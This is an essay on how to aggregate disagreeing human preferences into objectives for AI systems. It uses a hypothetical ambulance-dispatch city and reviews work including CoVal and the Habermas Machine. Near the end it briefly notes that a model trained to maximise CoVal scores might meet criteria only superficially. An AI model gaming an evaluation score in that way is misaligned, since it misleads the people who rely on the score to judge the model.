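If informed people would still disagree, a developer might try to maximise total welfare instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues examine the most ambitious version of this approach, in which a single powerful AI system infers the preferences of all humans, uses them to estimate humanity's social welfare function and optimises it. Harsanyi's theorem is the usual theoretical support for the approach. Their objections to it range from problems with the data to political problems.

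The preferences that developers collect may not measure what matters. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers measures immediate enjoyment, not what they think is right all things considered. If most annotators do not notice some form of discrimination, a system trained on their majority judgments will almost certainly do harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto and choosing annotators from the people most exposed to a harm, who also tend to know more about it. A defender of aggregation can accept all this, since it only calls for better questions and different weights. The other objections would apply even if the data were perfect.

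One of these is incomparability. A single person may be unable to compare two options, and comparisons between people are harder still, though some are easy, as when one person's refusal to wear a mask would save him some inconvenience but make someone else severely ill. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that every comparison between people, even an easy one, needs a moral justification, which utility theory alone cannot provide.

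Optimising humanity's preferences would also be extremely hard to compute. Austrian economists argued that central planners could not do the calculations an economy requires. An AI planner would also have to infer everybody's preferences from limited information. Computer scientists have shown that some problems of planning under uncertainty are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, and that many others require impractical amounts of computation. Decentralised decisions, such as those in competitive markets, can sometimes require exponentially less computation.

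Finally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the project politically infeasible. They argue that impartial benevolence conflicts with the incentives of every developer with a realistic chance of building such a system. Even a company with a social mission must raise capital and obey its home government. The system would also concentrate immense power, and the history of central planning suggests that whoever held it would not produce the best outcome for society. They think a "tyranny of creator values" is more likely, which could be disastrous for people who live differently.

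Some of these arguments are weaker for smaller systems. Incomparability is as much a problem for a city as for humanity, because the dispatch table's scores mean little unless a point is worth the same to everyone. The computational argument mostly concerns a planner for the whole world. A city choosing among three objectives for 100 residents can do the sums by hand, and it couldn't leave the choice to separate decisions, since one ambulance can't go to two places. Political infeasibility is less of a problem for the city, because the council already runs the service and answers to voters in all three groups.

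The political objection is a serious warning about global systems, but it does not show that aggregate welfare is the wrong standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the rule a system follows from the standard by which people judge the results. A utilitarian could therefore agree that nobody should build the planner, and support negotiated rules because they would do the most good in practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this defence may be possible, but they prefer to justify negotiated rules by the agreement itself, a justification that does not require a universal account of better and worse consequences.

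The charge also creates a difficulty for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own proposal that stakeholders should negotiate the standards AI systems must meet. A company whose incentives stop it from serving everyone impartially will also be tempted to reject standards that cost it money. They answer that negotiation needs much less benevolence, because each party can gain from cooperating and good institutions discourage withdrawal. This is convincing for parties that have something to offer or withhold, but a poor district with neither could get almost nothing from the bargaining. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding idea of fairness, in which developers must justify a system's standards to each stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject. That would protect the district, but it fits the incentives less well than bargaining does, because a powerful company would need some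 reason other than profit to accept it.

### Norms for a role and principles held for different reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to meet standards suited to its social role. People would have to agree only on these standards, which are narrower than a ranking of possible states of the world. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and assistants would avoid harmful language. A good assistant would also not assume it knows what a person wants, would leave hard choices to her and would decline to help her harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train language models in roughly this way. When annotators judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, they are applying a standard for assistants, not reporting what they would like for themselves.

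This approach requires a role that people understand in much the same way. A new system may have no such role, and the norms of an old role may be unjust. Agreeing on a role can also leave the main dispute unresolved. Everyone in the city might agree that a good dispatcher is prompt and takes no bribes, but a dispatcher could meet that description while pursuing A, B or C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that society has to negotiate the standards, not simply inherit them, and that this is likely to be far easier than agreeing on a scale for all consequences. They may be right, but that depends largely on how precise the standards have to be.

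Rawls thought that reasonable people would always hold different beliefs about how to live. Gabriel concludes that even someone who had found the true morality couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, and that building it into AI would impose it on them. An overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral theories agree on shared principles, avoids this. But each group must be able to endorse the principles from within its own outlook, and the principles must give enough guidance to act on.

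Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate. Some people support them because they regard life as sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state. Writers have also found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid certain acts and give a designer little help in setting priorities. Rights to goods and services would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also developed mainly to govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an AI system.

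Existing codes of AI ethics show the same trade-off between support and guidance. Gabriel cites a 2019 survey of 84 documents by Anna Jobin and colleagues, which found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. It also found substantial differences over what these principles meant, who had to follow them and how to apply them. One person may think fairness only forbids biased decisions, while another thinks it also covers who gains and loses from the technology. Companies and private industry had produced the largest share of the codes, and much of the world had little part in writing them. In 2020 Gabriel therefore thought it might be too early to speak of a consensus. He still aimed for one, but said it would have to include more people, give concrete guidance and keep its support once people had seen the principles in practice.

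### What a 20-minute limit would settle

Suppose all three groups in the dispatch city accept a much more precise principle, "no district waits more than 20 minutes". Outer residents want the protection for themselves. Central residents think it is a small sacrifice to protect relatives who live further out, and residents of the poorer districts believe that everyone has a right to a basic service. The table gives the longest wait in each area under the three original objectives and under a fourth, which minimises the average response time within that limit.

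| Objective | Centre | Outer districts | Poorer districts | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shortest average response time | 8 min | 26 min | 12 min | No |
| B: cap on the longest wait | 11 min | 15 min | 17 min | Yes |
| C: priority for districts in the worst health | 16 min | 19 min | 7 min | Yes |
| A with the limit added | 9 min | 20 min | 13 min | Yes |

The principle excludes A, which is progress because no pairwise vote could settle the matter while A was available. If only B and C remain, B wins by 75 to 25. The residents of the poorer districts, who rank B last, have then helped to remove the only objective that could beat it. They may still support the principle, but the city should make sure they know this before treating their support as informed.

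The disagreement returns with the fourth objective. If each group wants its own longest wait to be shorter, the limited version of A replaces A in the majority cycle, with the same majorities as before, even though every plan in the cycle now satisfies the principle. The choice of limit also matters, because a limit of 18 minutes would leave only B in the table and a limit of 30 would leave every plan. Residents who had agreed only that "no district should wait too long" would not yet have agreed on a limit or a plan.

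Other gaps appear when the dispatcher starts work. The clock might start when the caller rings or when an ambulance sets out. The limit might cover every call or only a district's average, and it might or might not apply in a snowstorm. The limit also treats waits of 5 and 19 minutes alike, although the difference could decide whether a patient with a stopped heart survives. If two districts call and only one ambulance can arrive in time, the dispatcher will break the limit whatever it does. The residents' reasons now matter, because people who regard the service as a right and people who regard it as insurance may want different exceptions.

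Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that such gaps are a normal part of alignment. People have to judge how to read a principle, when it applies and which principle comes first. Razeghi cites evidence that in a substantial share of the labelled comparisons developers use to train models, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* similarly argues that when projects give AI a list of publicly agreed principles, it is often unclear whether a model is upholding one of them.

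According to Razeghi, many of these judgments become visible only in how a model behaves in use. An audit of responses from another source can miss failures if the model's own responses follow a different pattern. Checking the city's dispatcher against last year's calls would not be enough, because its own choices would leave the ambulances in different places.

### Rulings, claims and contracts with gaps

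If principles leave so many cases open, people could try to agree on the cases themselves. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements that people reach without settling the deeper theory behind them "incompletely theorised agreements". Judges who disagree about the purpose of punishment may still agree, for narrow reasons, that a particular sentence is too harsh. Residents could similarly review a hundred pairs of emergency calls and agree, for most pairs, on who should get the ambulance. This approach requires cases detailed enough to judge and an authority that keeps the rulings consistent.

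Extending the rulings to a new case is difficult because it requires some view of why they were right, which the parties avoided discussing. Lawyers partly solve this by comparing a new case with the nearest precedents, often without a general theory. A reward model also extends many separate judgments to new cases, but its score doesn't show why it treats two cases as similar. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* argues that principles have an advantage here, because the public can understand and evaluate them more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. Rulings probably work best as a test of a proposed principle. If residents accept the 20-minute limit but reject what it implies in half of the cases, they have reason to reconsider the limit.

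Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, shift attention to what a system owes the people it affects. They argue that two common targets for alignment (following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless) give too little guidance to systems that deal with several parties in many settings. They also argue that neither target adequately addresses the need to justify a system's operation to people with different values. They propose aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes. This requires people to see one another's claims as deserving an answer, but not to share a view of the good life.

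A question for this account is how to treat claims of unequal strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that randomness is sometimes appropriate in algorithmic decisions. If two patients had nearly equal claims to an ambulance, a lottery would give each a chance and avoid always favouring the same kind of patient. But few people would want a lottery between a patient having a heart attack and one with a broken wrist. Somebody therefore has to decide how strong the claims are, and the residents may disagree about that too.

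Gabriel has elsewhere set a partial standard for AI in public institutions, which must support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. In the city this could support C, though an outer resident might reply that the worst-off person is whoever waits longest. A defender of the account can reasonably answer that the fair process exists to settle such disputes, but this makes the choice of process more important.

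Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not state what the parties must do in every circumstance, usually because nobody can foresee every circumstance or because writing them all down would cost too much. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI, arguing that an objective given to a system resembles an incomplete contract because its designers will have left things out. Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and culture supply terms that nobody wrote down. An ambulance driver whose contract says only that she must arrive within 20 minutes knows that she may not drive through a crowded playground. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI systems that could fill gaps as people do, by connecting a stated objective to the institutions around it.

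On this view, stakeholders can start with an incomplete objective, provided they accept a source of further terms and the system can draw on it. A short list of rules with a trusted way to interpret them may therefore be a better specification than a longer list without one.

But institutions may give no answer, or conflicting answers, on the questions that divide stakeholders. Law and custom forbid the playground route, but they may not settle the choice between B and C. A system may also fail to detect a gap, as when a language model suggests a diagnosis without having seen the patient's full medical history. And whoever fills the gaps gains power over the objective. A court usually acts after somebody complains, whereas a dispatcher may have applied its own interpretation to thousands of calls before anyone does. The best reply is that people live with similar problems in ordinary contracts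 and can limit this power by specifying who may interpret the objective, how quickly they must review its use and how stakeholders can appeal. The city's review panel could fill this role for the 20-minute limit, but residents would have to agree on the panel.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest another way to fill gaps, which is to follow the terms the parties would have agreed on if they had negotiated. This spares people from negotiating every detail. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin consider a related theory called resource-rational contractualism, in which people approximate the agreement ideal negotiators would reach, using shortcuts when full negotiation would take too many resources. They suggest that a version centred on impartial deliberation could identify principles for AI and help systems reason efficiently. Both ideas work well for minor gaps,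 but for a major one the parties may disagree about what they would have agreed to, and they have no actual agreement to check.

### The regress

A procedure is meant to help people who cannot agree on an outcome, but they may disagree about the procedure too. They may then disagree about how to settle that disagreement, and so on without end. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020) raises this problem, and Gabriel acknowledges that voting on principles for AI could lead to such a regress.

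In the dispatch city, the groups can disagree about the order of the pairwise votes in exactly the same way as they disagree about the objectives. The order decides which objective wins, so each group will want the order that produces its favourite. A majority vote on the order would then run into the same cycle as a vote on the objectives.

Handing the decision to experts also moves the disagreement, because people who disagree about values are likely to disagree about who is an expert on them. CERTAIN's *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* summarises a paper on this choice by Kevin Baum (not the Baum cited earlier) and Andre Steingrüber. They argue that uncertainty about what is right, and about how to find out, leaves a gap in the justification for any method of alignment, which political justification must help to fill. Defenders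 of democracy can appeal to its results or its legitimacy, but Baum and Steingrüber conclude that it is harder to defend than people commonly assume.

Rawls's veil of ignorance looks more promising. It asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so nobody could favour a procedure for its effect on their own district. But theorists disagree about what people would choose behind it. Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would weight everybody equally, which selects B in the dispatch city. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil might give priority to the worst-off. If the city judges each objective by its lowest score, C wins with 4, against 2 for B and 1 for A. The veil removes self-interest as a cause of the dispute but leaves disagreement about risk and equality. People can also refuse to use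 it, for instance because they don't want to set aside their religion when choosing how to live with others.

The regress does stop if everyone actually accepts a procedure, even for different reasons. This is more likely when the procedure will cover many future decisions. Residents can work out who gains from the voting order in a single decision about ambulances, but not who will gain from a general rule over 20 years of council business. But a group that expects to be in the minority every time has good reason to hold out for more protection.

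Using separate systems can also stop it, because no common decision is then needed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that where an AI system has little effect on anyone but its users, people who disagree can each run their own and lose only the benefits of cooperating. Where systems seriously harm others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards, but admit that conflict or exploitation could result. Separate systems aren't an option for residents of the city, because they can't opt out of a shared ambulance service.

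An existing authority stops the regress in practice. The council has the power to choose a dispatcher, and it can do so before anyone agrees on an ideal voting rule. This settles who decides, but whether the losers should accept the result depends on the council's legitimacy. This solution also offers little help for an AI system used worldwide, because no comparable body exists at that scale.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that adding up preferences makes the problem worse, because somebody must first decide how to weight and compare everyone's preferences. This is a fair reply to supporters of aggregation, but it does not resolve the regress. Gabriel's response, which follows Amartya Sen, does more to address it because it does not require a perfect way to combine people's views. Such a method probably does not exist, so people can discuss the available procedures, support the best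 one and improve it later. The regress continues forever only if each procedure must first be approved through another. Without that requirement, the council can begin with an imperfect procedure, provided that residents have a real chance to change it.

It still matters who takes part at the start. Even if all 100 residents accepted the council's procedure, their vote would not show that the people who commute into the centre each day and depend on the same ambulances had agreed to it.

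## Deciding whose preferences count and collecting them

If the council leaves the commuters out at the start, no later step can bring their preferences back in. Baum treats standing, or whose preferences count, as a separate decision from measurement and aggregation. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) summarises his view as that all three "require the imposition of the designer's values".

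A designer cannot stay neutral just by following existing practice. If she uses the electoral roll to decide who has standing, she adopts earlier lawmakers' choice to leave out children and many commuters. To measure preferences, she must decide whether to ask residents which objective would be best for them or which would be fairest to the city. An outer resident who wants B for himself might answer C to the question about fairness. When she aggregates the answers, giving everyone an equal say is also a moral position, even if a familiar one. Somebody has to make these choices, but it doesn't follow that they are all equally arbitrary. The designer can publish her reasons, or leave the choices to a council that answers to voters.

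### Who has standing

The law sometimes decides whose interests an AI system must put first. Benthall and Shekman discuss systems run by fiduciaries, which are people or firms, such as doctors and trustees, with a legal duty of loyalty and care to someone else. The designer of such a system has to identify its beneficiaries, who may not be its operators, before making any technical decisions. A medical system, for example, may have to serve patients' interests while taking instructions from hospital staff.

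Where no such duty applies, the designer has to choose an electorate, and the choice can change the result. For each of six possible electorates for the dispatch city, the table shows which objective, if any, beats both others by majority and which has the highest total score.

| Who has standing | Centre | Outer districts | Poorer districts | Majority winner | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
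| All 100 residents | 40 | 35 | 25 | None (a cycle) | B |
| Residents who called an ambulance last year | 16 | 2 | 12 | A | A |
| All residents and 30 commuters | 70 | 35 | 25 | A | B |
| Ten residents drawn by lot (one possible draw) | 6 | 3 | 1 | A | B |
| One organisation for each group | 1 | 1 | 1 | None (a cycle) | B and C tie |
| All residents, with the poorer districts counting double | 40 | 35 | 50 | None (a cycle) | C |

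Users are the easiest people to reach, since they already deal with the system. In this example, most callers live in the centre, so A wins. The poorer districts have the highest rate of calls. Only two callers live in the outer districts, where people drive to hospital themselves because they have learnt that ambulances arrive late. The outer districts therefore lose most of their say, even though the service has failed them. Users are a better electorate for a system that affects nobody else, such as a private note-taking assistant.

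Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone affected as a stakeholder, often the public at large. In the dispatch city, this would add the commuters, who need ambulances near their workplaces and so share the central residents' preferences. Their votes would be enough to end the majority cycle in favour of A. It is hard to decide where to stop adding people, because a neighbouring town that lends its ambulances on busy nights also has a stake, as do people who will move to the city next year. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that identifying and empowering marginalised people takes institutional work that their formal framework cannot replace.

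A random sample keeps the electorate small enough for its members to study the question, as they do in a citizens' assembly. But a small sample can be unrepresentative by chance. If the city draws ten residents by lot, there is about a 5% chance that none lives in a poorer district, and about a 15% chance that central residents form a majority and can impose A. Drawing eight people from the centre, seven from the outer districts and five from the poorer ones would avoid both problems. The city would still need a list of names to draw from, and it could not choose anyone missing from that list.

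Organisations can represent people who lack the time or technical knowledge to take part. Bachmann and colleagues suggest advocacy groups, civil society organisations and regulators. With one seat for each group in the city, B and C tie on total score, because the poorer districts now carry as much weight as the centre. If a charity for heart patients gets a fourth seat and scores the objectives as the poorer districts do, C wins with 30 points, against 23 for A and 22 for B. Whoever draws up the list of organisations can therefore decide the outcome, and people whom no organisation represents get no seat.

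Weighting preferences by stake gives more influence to the people a system affects most. This violates anonymity, a standard condition in social choice theory that requires a rule to ignore who cast which vote. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is the right requirement for AI, partly because a system that ignored everybody would satisfy it. Fiduciary law also allows unequal weights. According to Benthall and Shekman, a trustee's duty of impartiality forbids self-interest and favouritism but does not require treating beneficiaries equally.

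The city would need to check whether its scores already reflect the size of each person's stake. A resident with a weak heart may give C a 10 because she is more likely to need an ambulance, and extra weight would then count her need twice. Votes and rankings do not show how much is at stake, so the case for weighting them is stronger.

If nobody can opt out of a service, the best starting point is probably to count the preferences of everyone affected, and sampling people from each area is a practical way to consult them. Counting only users' preferences would be the hardest choice to defend.

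Interested parties may also try to change who belongs to the electorate. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* discusses how people might alter society itself to get the result they want, through means such as fertility policy or genocide. A much milder example would be a council redrawing the boundary of the ambulance service to exclude a district. Baum argues that ethics has to distinguish good kinds of manipulation from bad ones, and that governance has to act on the distinction.

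### When people get a say

People can have standing in some decisions about a system but not others. Bachmann and colleagues identify eight points in the development and use of an AI system at which affected people could take part. In the dispatch city, each point would raise a different question.

| Decision point | Question in the dispatch city |
|---|---|
| Authorising the use | Should an AI system dispatch ambulances at all? |
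| Collecting data | Whose past calls should it learn from? |
| Labelling data | Who decides which past calls were urgent? |
| Choosing the type of model | Is it worth accepting slower responses for a model that staff can explain? |
| Setting objectives and metrics | Should it pursue A, B or C? |
| Fine-tuning | How should it handle cases that the objective leaves open? |
| Evaluating and deploying | Do the trial results meet the agreed thresholds? |
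| Running the system | What live information may it use, and which principle gives way in a conflict? |

A city that consults residents only on the objective has already made several decisions that affect the result. If the system learns only from calls that reached the switchboard, it will underestimate need in the outer districts, where people drive themselves to hospital, and a later vote for B would not correct the data.

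The decision to authorise the system comes first because the best solution may not involve AI. People could vote yes or no before development begins. Bachmann and colleagues concentrate on conditional approval, in which people set minimum requirements for the finished system. People might accept software that filters job applications, for example, only if its bias is low enough. If they disagree about the threshold, the city could use the median of their proposals, which limits the influence of extreme answers. Bachmann and colleagues also want separate approval for each new use, so permission to use a system for dispatching ambulances would not cover police patrols.

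The right weights may differ between decisions. Paramedics may deserve more say over which past calls were urgent than over whether the centre or the outskirts should wait longer. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to set the weights, so that technical arguments cannot override the public. But somebody would have to choose the council's members, which again means deciding whose preferences count.

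Bachmann and colleagues offer a framework but report no trials of public involvement. Eight rounds of consultation would also take a lot of time, and people might stop replying. A small city might do better to consult widely on authorisation, objectives and deployment, and let organisations with technical staff represent residents on the choice of model.

### Ways of asking

Once the city has chosen an electorate, it needs a way to find out what those people want. The table compares five methods for an electorate of all 100 residents.

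| Method | What the residents would answer | What the answers leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two objectives | 65 prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C and 60 prefer C to A | How strongly people feel |
| Ranking all three | 40 answer A, B, C; 35 answer B, C, A; 25 answer C, A, B | How strongly people feel |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | The averages are 5.85 for A, 7.20 for B and 6.20 for C | Whether a 7 means the same to everyone |
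| Voting on statements that others wrote | All agree that "no district waits more than 20 minutes" | Concerns that nobody turned into a statement |
| Discussion | Answers may change as people talk | The views of people who stay silent |

People can choose between two options quickly, so this method suits language models, which can produce far more responses than anyone could rank. Ranking is more tiring but gives more information per option read, since ranking ten responses settles 45 pairs. People can also rate criteria, such as "reaches every district within 20 minutes", instead of whole options. Criteria help explain why someone prefers an option, and a designer can apply them to options that nobody has seen yet.

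Voting on statements lets participants help set the agenda, because they can propose ideas the designer had not considered. The results still depend on which statements people see and on their wording. Discussion also lets people learn from one another and revise their views, but it takes the most time, and confident speakers may have too much influence.

A designer could also infer preferences from behaviour instead of asking. Benthall and Shekman point out that many different objectives can explain the same behaviour, and that people do not always act in their own interest. The outer residents who drive to hospital might appear not to want ambulances, when in fact they have given up on them.

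### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

Developers of language models often collect a single comparison from each person, or discard the record of who gave which answer. Suppose half the answers favour one response and half favour another. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that three different populations could produce this result. Everyone may be unsure and answer differently from one day to the next. People may be firmly divided into two equal camps. Or nobody may have a preference, and everyone picks at random because the form requires an answer.

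Saravanan and colleagues describe each question with three quantities. The average preference, $\mu$, runs from −1 if everyone always picks one option to 1 if everyone always picks the other. Lasting disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance between people in their average answers. The remaining quantity, $\alpha$, is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. Anonymous forced choices reveal $\mu$, but they limit the other two only to the range

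$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

In the dispatch city, a vote of 65 to 35 for A over B gives $\mu = 0.3$, so $\alpha$ could be as high as 0.7. If it is, only 30 residents want A and the other 70 have no preference. If those 70 choose at random, about 35 of them will pick A, for a total of about 65. Alternatively, all 100 residents might have firm preferences, which would make $\tau$ 0.91. The council would probably want to treat these two cases differently, but the votes would look the same.

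Asking people the same question twice lets us measure $\tau$. If residents have firm preferences, two people chosen at random will disagree 45.5% of the time, but nobody will disagree with their own earlier answer. The difference between these two disagreement rates is always $\tau / 2$. Adding a "no preference" option lets us measure $\alpha$, and we need both changes to identify all three quantities. However, people may remember their first answer and repeat it to appear consistent, which would make a guess look like a firm preference.

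Saravanan and colleagues have tested their method only on synthetic data. Their formulas guarantee a correct diagnosis of one question with 95% confidence if the true values are at least 0.2 away from the cut-offs and there are about 15,300 ordinary answers, 3,800 repeated pairs and 240 answers with the extra option. These requirements are conservative, since 512 ordinary answers and at most 64 of each other kind gave reliable results in the simulations.

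One comparison per person cannot show how equally a response benefits people. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both have an average value of 2, and each wins half of the comparisons. Someone who wanted to avoid inequality would choose the first response, but could not identify it from these comparisons.

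*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) examines how much more information is necessary. It represents each option as a list of features and each person as a set of weights on those features. One comparison per person then reveals the population's average weights, which are enough to find the option with the highest average utility, but it doesn't reveal how far people differ from that average. For example, if everyone has a counterpart with exactly the opposite weights, every comparison will split 50–50, whatever the two sides disagree about. Two comparisons per person reveal the full distribution of weights, because they show which answers come from the same person. A single graded question, which people answer only if they have a strong preference, can do the same.

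These results depend on strong assumptions. Utility has to be a weighted sum of the features, and the designer must be able to find a pair of options that differ in any desired combination of them. Ge and colleagues also give everyone's set of weights the same overall size. This builds in a comparison between people by assuming that nobody cares more than anyone else about the issues as a whole. Halpern and colleagues explain that without assumptions of this kind, pairwise comparisons of responses may not be enough to determine which of two responses has the higher average utility.

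Another option is to show people three responses and ask for the best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-three choices can show how people's preferences for different options are correlated, which pairwise choices cannot. The proof assumes that utilities follow a normal distribution that allows positive or negative correlations between options. The standard model for training reward models leaves out these correlations. Suppose half of all passengers prefer red buses to blue ones, and passengers are evenly divided between two companies' red buses. The standard model gives the three buses equal scores and predicts that two-thirds of passengers will choose a red bus, although only half prefer red.

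The next table shows what the city would learn from each type of question if every pair of objectives split 50–50.

| Population | Share who prefer B to both A and C in two comparisons | Choices in a best-of-three question |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent and guesses | 25% | One-third each |
| Half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A | 0% | Half choose A, half choose C and nobody chooses B |
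| All six possible rankings are equally common | 33% | One-third each |

Two comparisons per person distinguish all three populations. A best-of-three question identifies the two opposed camps, but it cannot distinguish people who guess from people whose firm rankings are evenly spread. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues had to fix the zero and the scale of utility in advance, because choices reveal neither. Their method improved personalised predictions on several real datasets, but it does not show whether one person's loss is larger than another's gain.

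### CoVal: recording the reasons behind a preference

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to find out why people prefer one response to another. About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part, the same group OpenAI had surveyed for a study published in August 2025. Each person saw up to 20 invented prompts on subjects where values matter, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and then rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants did not see.

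The team used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, or roughly 15 per prompt. To score a response, the team adds up the contributions of the criteria it meets and divides by the highest achievable total. If $n$ people gave a criterion a mean rating of $\bar{r}$, its contribution is

$$\bar{r} \times n^{1/4}$$

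A criterion with a mean rating of 5 from 16 people contributes $5 \times 2 = 10$, while one with a rating of 9 from a single person contributes $9 \times 1 = 9$. If these were the only two criteria, a response that met just the first would score 10 out of 19, or about 53%. Using the mean alone would put the single person's criterion ahead by 9 to 5, and adding up all the ratings would put the shared one ahead by 80 to 9. Multiplying the mean by the fourth root of the number of raters is a compromise that still gives individuals a lot of influence. For example, one person's 9 counts for more than a mean of 4 from 16 people, which contributes 8.

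The score can also hide disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight rate it at −10, the mean is 0 and the criterion contributes nothing, as if all 16 had been indifferent. Asking for ratings does not solve the problem of the evenly divided population if the designer keeps only the average.

Hitzig and colleagues released a full version of the dataset and a shorter one, CoVal-core, which has at most four criteria per prompt. They made the shorter version by merging similar criteria and choosing the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other. This removes most of the evidence of conflict. In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without breaking the law. The full version includes positive ratings both for stating a clear moral objection and for keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The shorter version omits both criteria and keeps a legal warning,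 a challenge to sexist stereotypes, the business case for women leaders and an instruction not to encourage job advertisements aimed only at men. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

They tested the scores in a further study with 982 people, 685 who had taken part before and 297 new participants from 31 countries. For 140 of the prompts, participants ranked the response that had come first in the original study, a rewrite based on the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be more helpful and clear. The response with the higher CoVal score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This held for both versions of the dataset and for both returning and new participants.

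That figure should be compared with how often people agree with each other. If 70% of people prefer one response, even a perfect score can match only 70% of them, and two random people will agree just 58% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues mark the agreement between raters on their results chart but do not give the number in the text. So although the win rate is modest, disagreement between raters may explain much of the shortfall from 100%.

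The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better. The full version put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, and the shorter version 76%. An average is easier to predict because it smooths out individual differences, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of people would agree with the scores. The similar results are also weak evidence that the shorter version loses little, since a minority's criteria may barely affect an average ranking.

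CoVal's main advantage is that critics can inspect its criteria. OpenAI used it to compare five versions of its GPT-5 models and found that a version more willing to comply with harmful requests scored lowest. One criterion, for a prompt from a parent who wants to discuss homosexuality with a child, favours responses that encourage the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who objects to this criterion can remove it and see whether the models' ranking changes. Hitzig and colleagues present the score as a tool for diagnosis and warn against treating it as a measure of quality. A model trained to maximise it might learn to write long answers that meet each criterion only superficially.

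### Discussion and the Habermas Machine

CoVal records the reasons people already have. Discussion can change those reasons, but it is slow and hard to organise on a large scale. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could mediate such discussions. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of communicative action inspired it. Small groups in the United Kingdom used it to discuss divisive subjects, including Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage, climate change and universal childcare.

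Participants first wrote down their opinions. The model used these to draft a statement that the whole group might endorse, then revised it after participants criticised it. The researchers had trained the model over several rounds, using people's ratings, to produce statements that groups would approve of.

The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after using the model, but not after only sharing opinions. This suggests that the drafting and criticism mattered, not just exposure to other people's views. Tessler and colleagues also report that the statements gave dissenting views a prominent place instead of appealing only to the majority.

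This is good evidence that an AI mediator can help people write a statement they endorse, but weaker evidence that the method can produce an objective for an AI system. A model trained to win approval is rewarded for leaving out details that would divide the group, so its statements may be too vague to help the city choose between B and C. A mediator for this purpose would have to produce statements precise enough to exclude some options.

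Disagreement can also fall because people learnt something, felt pressure to agree or simply liked a well-written paragraph. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. A written exchange through a model may produce agreement without teaching people to deal with one another. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that a fair debate requires steps to make the participants representative.

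Researchers have also proposed and demonstrated other uses of language models in deliberation, such as representing people's judgments and facilitating discussions. But a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, notes that relatively little empirical work has tested how well they perform. The experiments in the United Kingdom do not show whether the same mediator would help people with much more at stake, such as residents who could lose ambulance cover.

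### How bad data can look like agreement

A leading question can produce a clear result that is a poor measure of what people want. The city could truthfully tell residents either that choosing B over A would cut the longest wait in the outer districts from 26 minutes to 15, or that it would raise the longest wait in the poorer districts from 12 minutes to 17. Benthall and Shekman cite research showing that people judge the same choice differently depending on whether a question presents it as a possible gain or a possible loss. The city can test for this by giving each wording to a random half of its sample. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the wording has affected the answers.

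The choice of questions can also lead people towards certain answers. OpenAI based the CoVal prompts on parts of its own Model Spec, and Hitzig and colleagues admit that the ready-made criteria may have anchored participants' responses. A participant who would never have thought of neutrality as a virtue may rate it highly after seeing it on a list. One solution is to ask people for their own criteria before showing them any others, and then have other participants rate the new ones. CoVal did not have other participants rate the new criteria, so each has only its author's rating.

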